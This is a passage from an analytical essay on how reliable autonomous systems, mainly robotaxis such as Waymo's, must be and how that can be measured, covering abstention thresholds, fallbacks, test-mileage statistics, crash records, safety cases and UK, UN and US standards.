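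The steps must also be easy to check. A program can easily compare two votes to see if they name the same disk and peg, but checking whether two surgical plans are equivalent is harder. Because the puzzle has a known solution, the team could measure the model's error rate on sample moves and work out how many votes it needed. They also gave the model the strategy, so the result shows that a model can carry out a plan reliably, not that it can make one. Driving has no list of exact moves to follow, and there is often no time to collect more votes.

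### Refusing uncertain cases

A classifier can decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, as Vendrov suggested for handwritten digits. Its coverage is the share of cases it still answers. The table uses invented numbers for a classifier that gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong, mostly when its confidence is low. In the last column, a person handles the cases the classifier declines and gets 1% of them wrong.

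| Coverage | Errors on accepted cases | Nines on accepted cases | Correct answers refused | Total errors, including the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 2.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 98% | 20 | 2.7 | 120 | 22 |
| 95% | 5 | 3.3 | 405 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 | 4.0 | 901 | 11 |

As coverage falls, the system becomes more reliable on the cases it accepts, but it must refuse more cases for each error removed. Refusing the first 200 cases removes 80 errors, while going from 95% to 90% coverage refuses another 500 cases and removes only four. At a 1% error rate, the person would make about five errors on those 500, so the combined number of errors rises. People may also get more than 1% of the refused cases wrong, since many will be hard for them too.

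Refusing low-confidence cases improves reliability only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, refusing half the cases would remove half the errors and leave reliability on the rest at two nines.

Unfamiliar inputs can break that link. A typical network divides all its confidence among the categories it learned in training. If those are only cars, trucks and pedestrians, it can't output "none of these", and it may classify a fallen billboard as a truck with 99% confidence. The designer chose the threshold using familiar cases, which don't show how the network will score a billboard. Suppose ten unfamiliar objects join the 10,000 cases in the table, and the network misclassifies five of them with high confidence. At 90% coverage, reliability on accepted cases falls from 4.0 nines to 3.2. Raising the threshold would mostly reject additional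 familiar cases.

Designers can also discard answers that show other signs that they may be wrong. MAKER discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, so it made the votes more independent. Discarding an answer did little harm because MAKER could call the model again.

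### Narrowing the operating domain

An operator can lower a system's failure rate by not using it in the conditions where it fails most often. If those conditions make up a share m of the system's use and cause a share f of its failures, the failure rate in the remaining conditions is (1−f)/(1−m) times the original overall rate. For example, if snow and construction sites make up 10% of a car's miles but cause 90% of its failures, excluding them cuts the rate ninefold, a gain of 0.95 nines. Excluding 10% of miles that cause 10% of the failures would not change the rate.

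The human benchmark has to change as well. If 30% of people's crashes happen on the excluded miles, leaving those miles out improves the human record by 0.11 nines, so the car gains only 0.84 nines relative to people. A robotaxi company that excludes snow should compare its cars with people driving on clear roads.

The limit also has to be enforced. A map can keep a car off unapproved roads, but the Waymo that stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge was there because of a routing error. Weather can change mid-trip, so refusing to start in bad weather is not enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a milder restriction for fog, in which the car drives slowly enough that an emergency stop is not dangerous.

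A system can gain nines by declining the hardest cases, but then it does less of the work. A taxi company with self-driving cars can turn passengers away in a snowstorm, but an ambulance service can't, so it would still need human drivers, and they would get all of the worst trips.

### Stopping safely

A system that can no longer continue can fall back to a state in which it does little harm. Suppose that once in 1,000 miles a car meets a problem it can't handle, and would crash if it carried on. If it notices 99% of these problems, the ones it misses cause a crash once every 100,000 miles. If its emergency stop fails once in 10,000 attempts, failed stops cause a crash about once in 10 million miles. The fallback therefore adds two nines, and a more reliable stop would add almost nothing unless the car also got better at noticing problems.

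The right fallback depends on the work. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on its wings. If the programs' outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures to continue the flight. A train can wait at a red signal, but an aircraft's fallback must be able to keep it flying and land it.

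A driverless taxi that stops on a side street usually does no worse than block the road, but on a freeway a stopped car is itself a hazard. In surgery, whether stopping is safe depends on when the robot stops. The robot that halted before touching a rabbit's tissue left the surgeon time to finish by hand, but one that halted after cutting an unclipped artery would leave the patient bleeding. An operating room therefore needs a surgeon ready to take over at once, which reduces the savings from automation.

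Even on a city street, the fallback can cause harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. Its software did not register that she was under the car. The robotaxi then pulled over, its usual response to a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

### Calling a remote helper

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help cars through ambiguous situations. Waymo explained in 2024 that its cars send these workers questions about the scene, but that the software stays in control and doesn't rely solely on their answers. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 44 feet every second, so a worker who takes ten seconds to reply can't prevent an imminent crash. Remote assistance mainly gets a car moving again after it has slowed or stopped, and it works only if the car can wait safely.

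Companies have published little about how often their cars need help. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, wrote in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise also told CNBC that its cars needed help every four or five miles and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If every request counted as a failure, the cars would have had 0.6 or 0.7 nines per mile. But a car may request help as a precaution, and these figures don't show how many requests would have led to a crash or even a long delay if no one had answered.

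Sharing helpers works as long as the cars need them at different times. If each car needs help 3% of the time, a fleet of 1,000 needs about 30 helpers on average, and 50 would nearly always be enough. But if 300 cars needed help at once, 250 would have to wait. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that some replies came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

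## How can anyone tell that the nines are there?

The gains from backups, refusals and remote help are only calculations until somebody measures how often the whole system fails. The simplest evidence is a long run without a failure. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less often than p per mile takes about 3/p failure-free miles. Each further nine divides p by ten, so it takes ten times the distance.

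The table shows how long this takes for 100 test cars that drive day and night at 25 miles an hour, and for a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does.

| Nines per mile | Failure-free miles needed | 100 test cars | Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 million | 7 weeks | 5 days |
| 7 | 30 million | 1.4 years | 7 weeks |
| 8 | 300 million | 14 years | 1.4 years |
| 9 | 3 billion | 137 years | 14 years |
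| 10 | 30 billion | 1,370 years | 144 years |

Each failure during the test increases the distance needed, from 3/p with no failures to 4.7/p with one and 6.3/p with two.

### RAND's calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If no one is killed, the number of miles needed is n = ln(1−C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving a mile without a death. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes R 0.9999999891. At 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles, or 12.5 years of driving by 100 test cars.

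Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. If a test records x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars must drive to show that they are safer than people. Their formula is n = λ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H−λ))², where n is the number of miles, H is the human death rate per mile, and λ is the cars' true death rate per mile. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives cars that are safer an 80% chance of passing the test. The cars need 11 billion miles if they are 20% safer than people, and 215 billion if they are only 5% safer.

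| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures assume that every mile carries the same independent risk, that the car does not change during the test, and that it drives in the same conditions as the people in the comparison. They also assume that the human rate is known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA puts it at 1.19 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025. That one-year drop raised the distance the car must drive without a death from 252 million to 272 million miles.

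RAND counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, but deaths in the same crash are not independent. The blog Driverless Future counted fatal crashes and got 291 million miles, which is close to RAND's figure.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raises the more serious objection that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes and therefore unsuitable for large improvements in safety. For a car that is 80% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles of test driving, which is less than a car with a perfect record would need. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. RAND's well-known figure of billions of miles therefore applies to modest improvements, and a company with a much safer car could prove the improvement in a few years.

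### Waymo's record on deaths

At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would have caused 3.0 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles. A record without a death would therefore just meet RAND's test, but people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars.

In January 2025, a crash in San Francisco involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed one person, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, reports that the Waymo was legally stopped when a speeding Tesla hit it.

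In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo. The car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Waymo's crash report (reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*). Understanding AI notes that the motorcyclist fell into the path of another car and died in hospital.

In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Alvarez reports that the Waymo had already slowed from 24 to 5 miles an hour because it had detected the man in the road (*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, 2026). Police said nobody was at fault.

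The Dallas death happened after June 2026 and outside the five areas in Waymo's figures, so the 271.3 million miles include two deaths. The number of deaths since then may rise further. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) describes a crash on November 16 that left one person with life-threatening injuries.

Waymo's cars have apparently caused no deaths, which puts the rate of such deaths at no more than 1.10 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. But two people have died in crashes involving its cars, and if those deaths count, the rate could be as high as 2.3, about twice the national average. Waymo would then need a total of 572 million miles to show with the same confidence that its rate is no higher than average. At its current pace, that would take until late 2027, even if nobody else died.

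Counting by fault fits the national average better, because that average counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, and so is close to the rate at which drivers cause deaths. Counting by involvement requires a higher benchmark, because it counts a death once for every vehicle in the crash, which means at least six times for the San Francisco death. If the average fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles, we would expect average drivers to be involved in 4.5 deaths over Waymo's distance. There would still be about a one-in-six chance of two or fewer, so Waymo's two deaths are weak evidence that its cars are safer.

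Fault is harder to establish than involvement, however. Waymo does not publish fault for its crashes because it considers this a legal question. But counting by involvement would miss a death in a crash like the one near the Golden Gate Bridge, in which nothing touched the Waymo.

The national average is also a poor benchmark for city streets. It includes rural highways, heavy trucks and motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. City streets have more crashes per mile but lower speeds, so their death rate could be higher or lower than average. Waymo advises against using a national average, and its human benchmark for serious crashes is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo would need 545 million miles without causing a death if the right death rate were half the national one, and 136 million if it were double.

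### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Aircraft designers would need a much longer test, because their target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand copies of the system running around the clock would need 342 years. The world's large jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, and at that rate they would need 38 years.

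Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot confirm the very low failure rates that safety-critical work requires. Butler and Finelli showed that the tests would take impractically long. They also objected to assuming that separate programs fail independently, and without that assumption, adding a second program does not shorten the test. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered somebody who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After seeing a system run for t hours without a failure, that person should put its chance of surviving another s hours at t/(t+s). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 10,000.

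Certifiers rely on analysis instead. For physical parts, engineers measure failure rates that are high enough to test, then calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures will occur. The calculation is accurate only if it allows for causes that disable several parts at once.

Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and aviation regulators do not assign it a failure rate. Their main software standard, DO-178C, requires more rigorous development as the consequences of failure get worse. At the strictest level, developers must trace the code to written requirements and test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Nobody has measured how many nines this process adds. The good record of airliners suggests that the process works for conventional software, but a neural network has no comparable requirements or conditions to check.

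### Shorter routes and what they assume

One way to shorten the test is to count less serious outcomes. Soon after RAND's report, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Bishop argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths, and that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. In a reply with the same title, Thomas (2016) said that this holds only if the cars face the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

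The method also assumes that the machine's crashes are no more likely to kill than people's. Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt this. Its figures include three serious crashes, two of which were presumably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. Average drivers would have had 58 serious crashes and, by the estimates above, 3 to 4.5 deaths, or one death for every 13 to 19 serious crashes. Two in three is a far higher rate, though the numbers are tiny. A plausible explanation is that a careful car prevents most of the crashes it could have caused, and those that remain include many in which somebody else was driving dangerously.

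Very minor crashes are a worse guide. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, an improvement of about one nine. Its rate of injury crashes did not fall by a comparable amount. Some of the change may be due to different reporting requirements rather than better driving.

Near misses are even more common than minor crashes. Suppose a car comes within one second of a collision once in 1,000 miles, and within half a second once in 10,000. Extending the trend to zero seconds would predict one collision in 100,000 miles, an estimate a company could make without having any collisions. The calculation assumes that collisions happen in the same way as near misses. That would hold for a car that brakes late for pedestrians, but not for one that occasionally fails to detect them. Such a car might have no near misses before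 it hits somebody, and if it did pass close to a pedestrian it had not detected, its logs might not record it.

Simulation can produce rare situations on demand, but its results depend on simulated sensors and people behaving like real ones, and on dangerous situations appearing as often as they do on the road. Running a simulation longer does not correct a mistake in how it models the world. Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler started with crashes that people had caused, so it could not show whether the software would cause new kinds of crashes.

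The result also depends on what the simulation holds fixed. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the company cited a model in which a fully attentive driver hit the child at about 14 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The model puts that driver in the same situation as the Waymo, so it does not test whether a careful person would have approached more slowly.

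A Bayesian argument combines the test results with earlier evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks a car has either a tenth of the human death rate or twice the human rate. If both seem equally likely, the car must drive 141 million miles without a death before the chance that it is the dangerous version falls below 5%. If earlier evidence already makes the safe version 90% likely, 36 million miles are enough. This assumes that the earlier evidence deserves that much trust and that the regulator has not left out the car's true death rate, which might be slightly higher than the human rate.

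At nine nines, almost all the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the test. A system that fails once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the acceptable rate, would still pass a 10,000-hour test 99% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini therefore concluded that Bayesian methods could not solve the problem unless somebody had very strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

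*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to get such evidence for image classifiers. The method divides the possible inputs into small regions and estimates how often each region will come up in use and how often the classifier will misclassify an image from it. Multiplying the two estimates for each region and adding the results gives the overall chance of an error. This result is only as good as the estimates of how often each region comes up. If the classifier misreads half the images in a region expected to come up once in a million images, that region limits it to 6.3 nines. If the region actually comes up once in 10,000, the limit is 4.3.

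Developers bring these kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They list the hazards, set a limit for each, and give evidence that the system stays within it. Waymo says it evaluates every new software release this way before the release carries passengers, and later uses its crash record to check the process. A safety case assumes that the list of hazards is complete and that several pieces of evidence don't rest on the same mistaken belief. An outside reviewer can look for gaps but may miss the same ones the developers did.

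Waymo's return to freeways shows how a safety case can fail. The company had paused freeway driving to improve how its cars handle construction sites. After the return, from October 1 to November 9, its cars were in eleven incidents involving closed lanes, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of Waymo's recall filings. Three cars entered an active construction zone, and another tried to get around a police roadblock. Nobody was hurt. California then ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard" (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)), and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere. Waymo already knew about the hazard and, if it followed its own process, had judged the cars ready to handle it.

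### New software and new cities

RAND's formula assumes that every mile tests the same system, but developers change their software constantly. If Waymo released new software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. If no one died in those miles, Waymo could conclude only that the version's death rate was below 17 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the national average. Injury crashes would reveal a bad version much sooner, since Waymo would expect about 12 in a month and average drivers would have about 66 over the same distance.

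Waymo combines the miles from all its versions. It argues that separating them would leave too little data on each version, and that researchers also combine data from several manufacturers when they study automatic braking. The combined record is a fair measure of how much good the technology has done so far, but it doesn't show whether the newest version is safe. Suppose one release in 100 contained a fault that killed somebody every 10 million miles. That release would be about nine times as deadly as the average driver, but it would raise the combined rate by only 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

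The case for rapid expansion has the same problem. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's results to those of a medical trial stopped early because the treatment works so well. After such a trial, patients get the treatment that was tested, but Waymo's future passengers will ride with software that did not exist when the company collected its data.

Waymo argues that the record supports its way of approving releases, not just the software that produced the record. If a process has approved many versions and the crash rate has stayed low, the next version will probably be safe too. This argument is reasonable for small changes, especially if the company tests each version on past incidents and tries it on a few cars first. It is weaker for a change unlike any the process has approved before.

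A new city raises a similar difficulty, because the software stays the same but the conditions change. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that tests a model on every X-ray it takes in a year. The test can show how well the model works at that hospital but not at another, and more X-rays from the same hospital would not change that. Likewise, another 100 million miles in Phoenix would provide little evidence of how well the cars drive in snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that they are probably much safer than people in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today."

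Waymo says its safety results stayed consistent as it added airports and Atlanta. The Atlanta data are good evidence of this for injuries, but not yet for serious crashes. Waymo had no serious crashes in its first 8.6 million miles there, but average drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 over the same distance, and about one time in seven they would have none by chance.

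## How much better than a person must the machine be?

A regulator who knew a driverless car's exact crash rate would still have to decide whether it was low enough. The table shows how many more nines of reliability than the average driver's each of the main candidate standards would require.

| Standard | Crashes compared with the average driver | Nines above average |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average driver | The same | 0 |
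| Slightly safer | 10% fewer | 0.05 |
| As safe as a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver | 33% fewer | 0.18 |
| Twice as safe | 50% fewer | 0.3 |
| Five times as safe | 80% fewer | 0.7 |
| Ten times as safe | 90% fewer | 1 |
| A hundred times as safe | 99% fewer | 2 |
| As safe as is practicable | Depends on cost | No fixed number |

Commentators have recommended that automated vehicles be from two to a hundred times as safe as human drivers, according to *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021). The highest recommendation is 50 times the lowest, a difference of 1.7 nines.

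"As safe as is practicable" means a company must keep improving its cars until the next improvement would cost more than it is worth. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year and causes a tenth as many deaths as average drivers would, or about 1.1 a year. Another nine would save about one life a year. If a regulator valued a life at $10 million, the company would have to add that nine only if it cost less than about $10 million a year. For a fleet a hundred times as large, the limit would be about $1 billion a year, so this standard gets stricter as the fleet grows.

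### The sober, attentive driver

Goodall's estimate for the sober, attentive driver comes from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles. Analysts compared 905 crashes with 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. Drivers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in about 19% of ordinary driving but in only 12% of crashes. Such drivers therefore have an estimated 13.5 crashes per million miles, compared with 20.2 for all drivers.

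Nearly all the difference comes from attention. Leaving out drunk driving alone lowers the crash rate by only 0.5%, because the study counted even low-speed bumps that did no damage. Alcohol plays a much larger part in fatal crashes. If drunk drivers caused 30% of deaths on 1% of the miles, leaving them out would add 0.15 nines. If the other good habits prevented deaths as often as they prevented minor crashes, the model driver would have about half the average death rate, an improvement of 0.3 nines. Waymo's lead of 0.75 nines for injury crashes would then shrink to between 0.4 and 0.6.

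People can do better still. Drivers with a child in the back seat crashed a third as often as the average driver, a difference of 0.5 nines. They may also have chosen quieter roads and safer times of day, so more careful driving may explain only part of the difference.

### Which drivers does the machine replace?

How many lives a driverless car will save depends on which drivers it replaces, as a reader of Vance's essay argued. A car with 10% fewer crashes than the average driver would have 35% more crashes than Goodall's model driver, so it would make the streets more dangerous if it replaced only careful drivers. For a passenger, the relevant comparison is between the car and whatever other ride is available at the time.

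A court judging one crash needs a standard for behaviour instead of a crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes Koopman's proposal that liability should depend on whether an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" could have handled the situation.

Who was at fault when a Waymo hit a child near a Santa Monica school depends on the standard the car is held to. Waymo compared its car with an attentive driver already travelling at the same speed. *Better Than Whom?* (Changing Lanes, 2026), an essay on the case, favours comparing it with professional drivers, whom we expect to slow down in advance.

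The essay also gives the main objections to that standard. If judges define reasonable caution only after a crash, every crash will look like carelessness, and companies may avoid busy streets altogether. In response, it proposes fixed rules for settings anyone can recognise in advance, such as school zones and construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators would promise not to treat a bad outcome as proof of fault. This seems fair, since pilots and doctors already work under similar professional standards.

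### What the law requires

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make the vehicles' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. A vehicle must also drive legally, which the Act defines as driving with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

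The government published its draft principles in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher. The department argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that requiring more than international rules do would delay the cars and their benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets one, some local crash records are unreliable, and the results would arrive only after the car was on the road.

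The ten draft principles therefore describe behaviour that inspectors can test before a car carries passengers, such as obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards. The department expects cars that behave like careful drivers to crash as rarely as careful drivers do, but a test drive is far too short to reveal a rare fault. The consultation closed on September 9, and the principles go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The government expects to finish the full set of rules by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026).

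EU countries apply UN vehicle regulations. A draft UN regulation on automated driving requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", which is almost the same wording as in the British Act. If adopted, the regulation should take effect in early 2027. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane keeping, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

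When Goodall reviewed US rules in 2021, no state or federal regulation set a maximum crash rate. NHTSA can order a company to repair a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk", so it usually acts after something has gone wrong on the road. A British regulator will instead assess whether a car drives well enough before it goes into use.

### The case for starting early

Demanding a large margin of safety can also lead to more deaths, because people keep driving while they wait for better machines. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It examines 500 scenarios that vary in how fast the cars improve, how quickly people adopt them and how much people drive. In the long term, waiting never saved lives, and its effect ranged from little difference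 to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

| | Start early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than average | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% better than average | By 2035 | From the start |
| Cars cover 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
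| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Most of the difference comes from people adopting the cars sooner and from the cars improving with use. The initial 10% advantage contributes very little. If cars with that advantage covered 5% of American miles, they would prevent about 180 of the country's 36,640 annual deaths. Kalra compared the cars with novice drivers, whom states license at a fairly low standard because they need to be on the road to get better (Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*).

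Waymo's record gives the second assumption only weak support, since its lead in injury crashes barely changed while its mileage more than doubled. Its cars were also far safer than average by the time anyone could measure them, so its regulators never had to decide about a car that was only 10% better. They could still face that choice with another company. (Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, which RAND disclosed, adding that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.)

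### New victims, unequal risk and backlash

Self-driving cars that cause fewer deaths than human drivers may still kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose cars 10% safer than the average driver replaced every American driver, and half of the people they killed would have survived with human drivers. The cars would save about 20,200 people a year and kill about 16,500 others. The net gain would be 3,700 lives, but only the people killed could be identified. Keeping human drivers, however, would lead to the deaths of about 20,200 people a year who would have survived with the machines.

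People seem to mind a death more when a safety device causes it. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid harm from the vaccine itself.

A lower average risk can also hide a higher risk to one group. If pedestrians accounted for 20% of deaths, a car that cut other deaths by 70% but doubled pedestrian deaths would still cut the total by 36%, an improvement of 0.2 nines over the average driver. The British draft rules this out with an instruction to developers to avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. Waymo does not seem to have shifted risk to pedestrians, since it reported 92% fewer injury crashes with them through January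 2025.

Kalra took the risk of backlash more seriously than any other objection. She warned that anger over one crash could halt the industry, and concluded that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the two RAND scenarios, starting early still saves more lives on average if the chance of a backlash that permanently ends driverless cars is below 47%, assuming that waiting carries no such risk. The industry continued after a 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, but Cruise itself later closed.

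### How safe do people want the cars to be?

In surveys, people ask for much more than a 10% improvement. Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what death rate they would accept, with some answering about human drivers and others about driverless cars. Goodall reports that half of each group would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from driverless cars, a difference of 0.85 nines. Liu and colleagues concluded that people would tolerate driverless cars 75% to 80% safer than human drivers, and would broadly accept them if they were 99% safer, or two nines.

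The absolute figures are doubtful, because respondents saw a figure that made American roads look about four times as safe as they are. The accepted rate for machines is 1.0 nines better than the rate respondents saw, but 1.6 nines better than the real rate. The gap between the accepted rates for people and machines is more informative, since both groups of respondents saw the same figures.

Shariff and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people chose the minimum safety they would require from either a self-driving taxi or a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. Many also overrated their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did. Somebody who believes this would consider a car only 10% safer than the average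 driver to be less safe than driving themselves. The second experiment, with 896 people, used rankings instead of percentages and got similar results.

The third experiment tested whether correcting this belief would lower the level of safety people demanded. Half of its 1,925 participants learned that most people overrate themselves. Their average estimate of their own driving fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also accepted less safe human drivers, but their requirement for machines did not detectably change. Overall, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, and a machine to be safer than 79%.

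These percentiles can't be converted into nines, because nobody has good data on how crash rates vary between individual drivers. Goodall points out that many people never crash, so a car might have to avoid crashing entirely to reach the 99th percentile.

More recent British research found less extreme demands. In six workshops across three places, the Department for Transport found moderate support for the careful and competent standard, and support rose when participants understood that this was stricter than the average driver. People's answers about imaginary cars may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Shariff and colleagues collected the responses for their third experiment in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Passengers have since taken millions of trips in Waymo's cars. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is close to the level that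 Liu and colleagues called tolerable, though its record on deaths is still too short to compare.

### One fault in every car

Even a low average failure rate may not be enough if the failures can all happen at once. Two fleets could each cause ten deaths a year on average. In the first, the deaths are independent, so the yearly total is nearly always between 2 and 20. The second normally kills nobody, but each year there is a 1% chance that a bad software update kills 1,000 people before anyone stops it. The second fleet has a 90% chance of killing nobody in its first ten years. Aviation regulators guard against this partly by setting a limit for each possible failure, as well as watching the overall accident rate.

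Waymo's trouble with school buses was a mild case of such a fault. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. All 3,067 cars in the fleet had the fault.

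In Austin, one Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, though nobody was hit. The city's school district asked Waymo to stop operating when students travel. Waymo refused, saying its repaired software did better around school buses than human drivers do (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

By mid-January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 24 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars (Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), and Atlanta's had counted nine. Waymo said that its cars met school buses thousands of times a week (Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If they met 2,000 a week for 20 weeks, 33 violations would be about one in 1,200 encounters, or 3.1 nines. The true reliability is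 probably lower, because other districts may not have recorded violations. Waymo could still be right about human drivers, but it has not given a human violation rate.

Although a shared fault affects every car, one repair can also reach every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet between November 5 and 17, eight weeks after the first known incident. No police force could correct 3,067 human drivers that quickly, and people still pass school buses illegally despite decades of fines.

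The repair did not end the violations. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, says that five human drivers passed the same bus. Correcting the August fault could not have prevented this incident, because the car had stopped properly and then acted on the worker's wrong answer.

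On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

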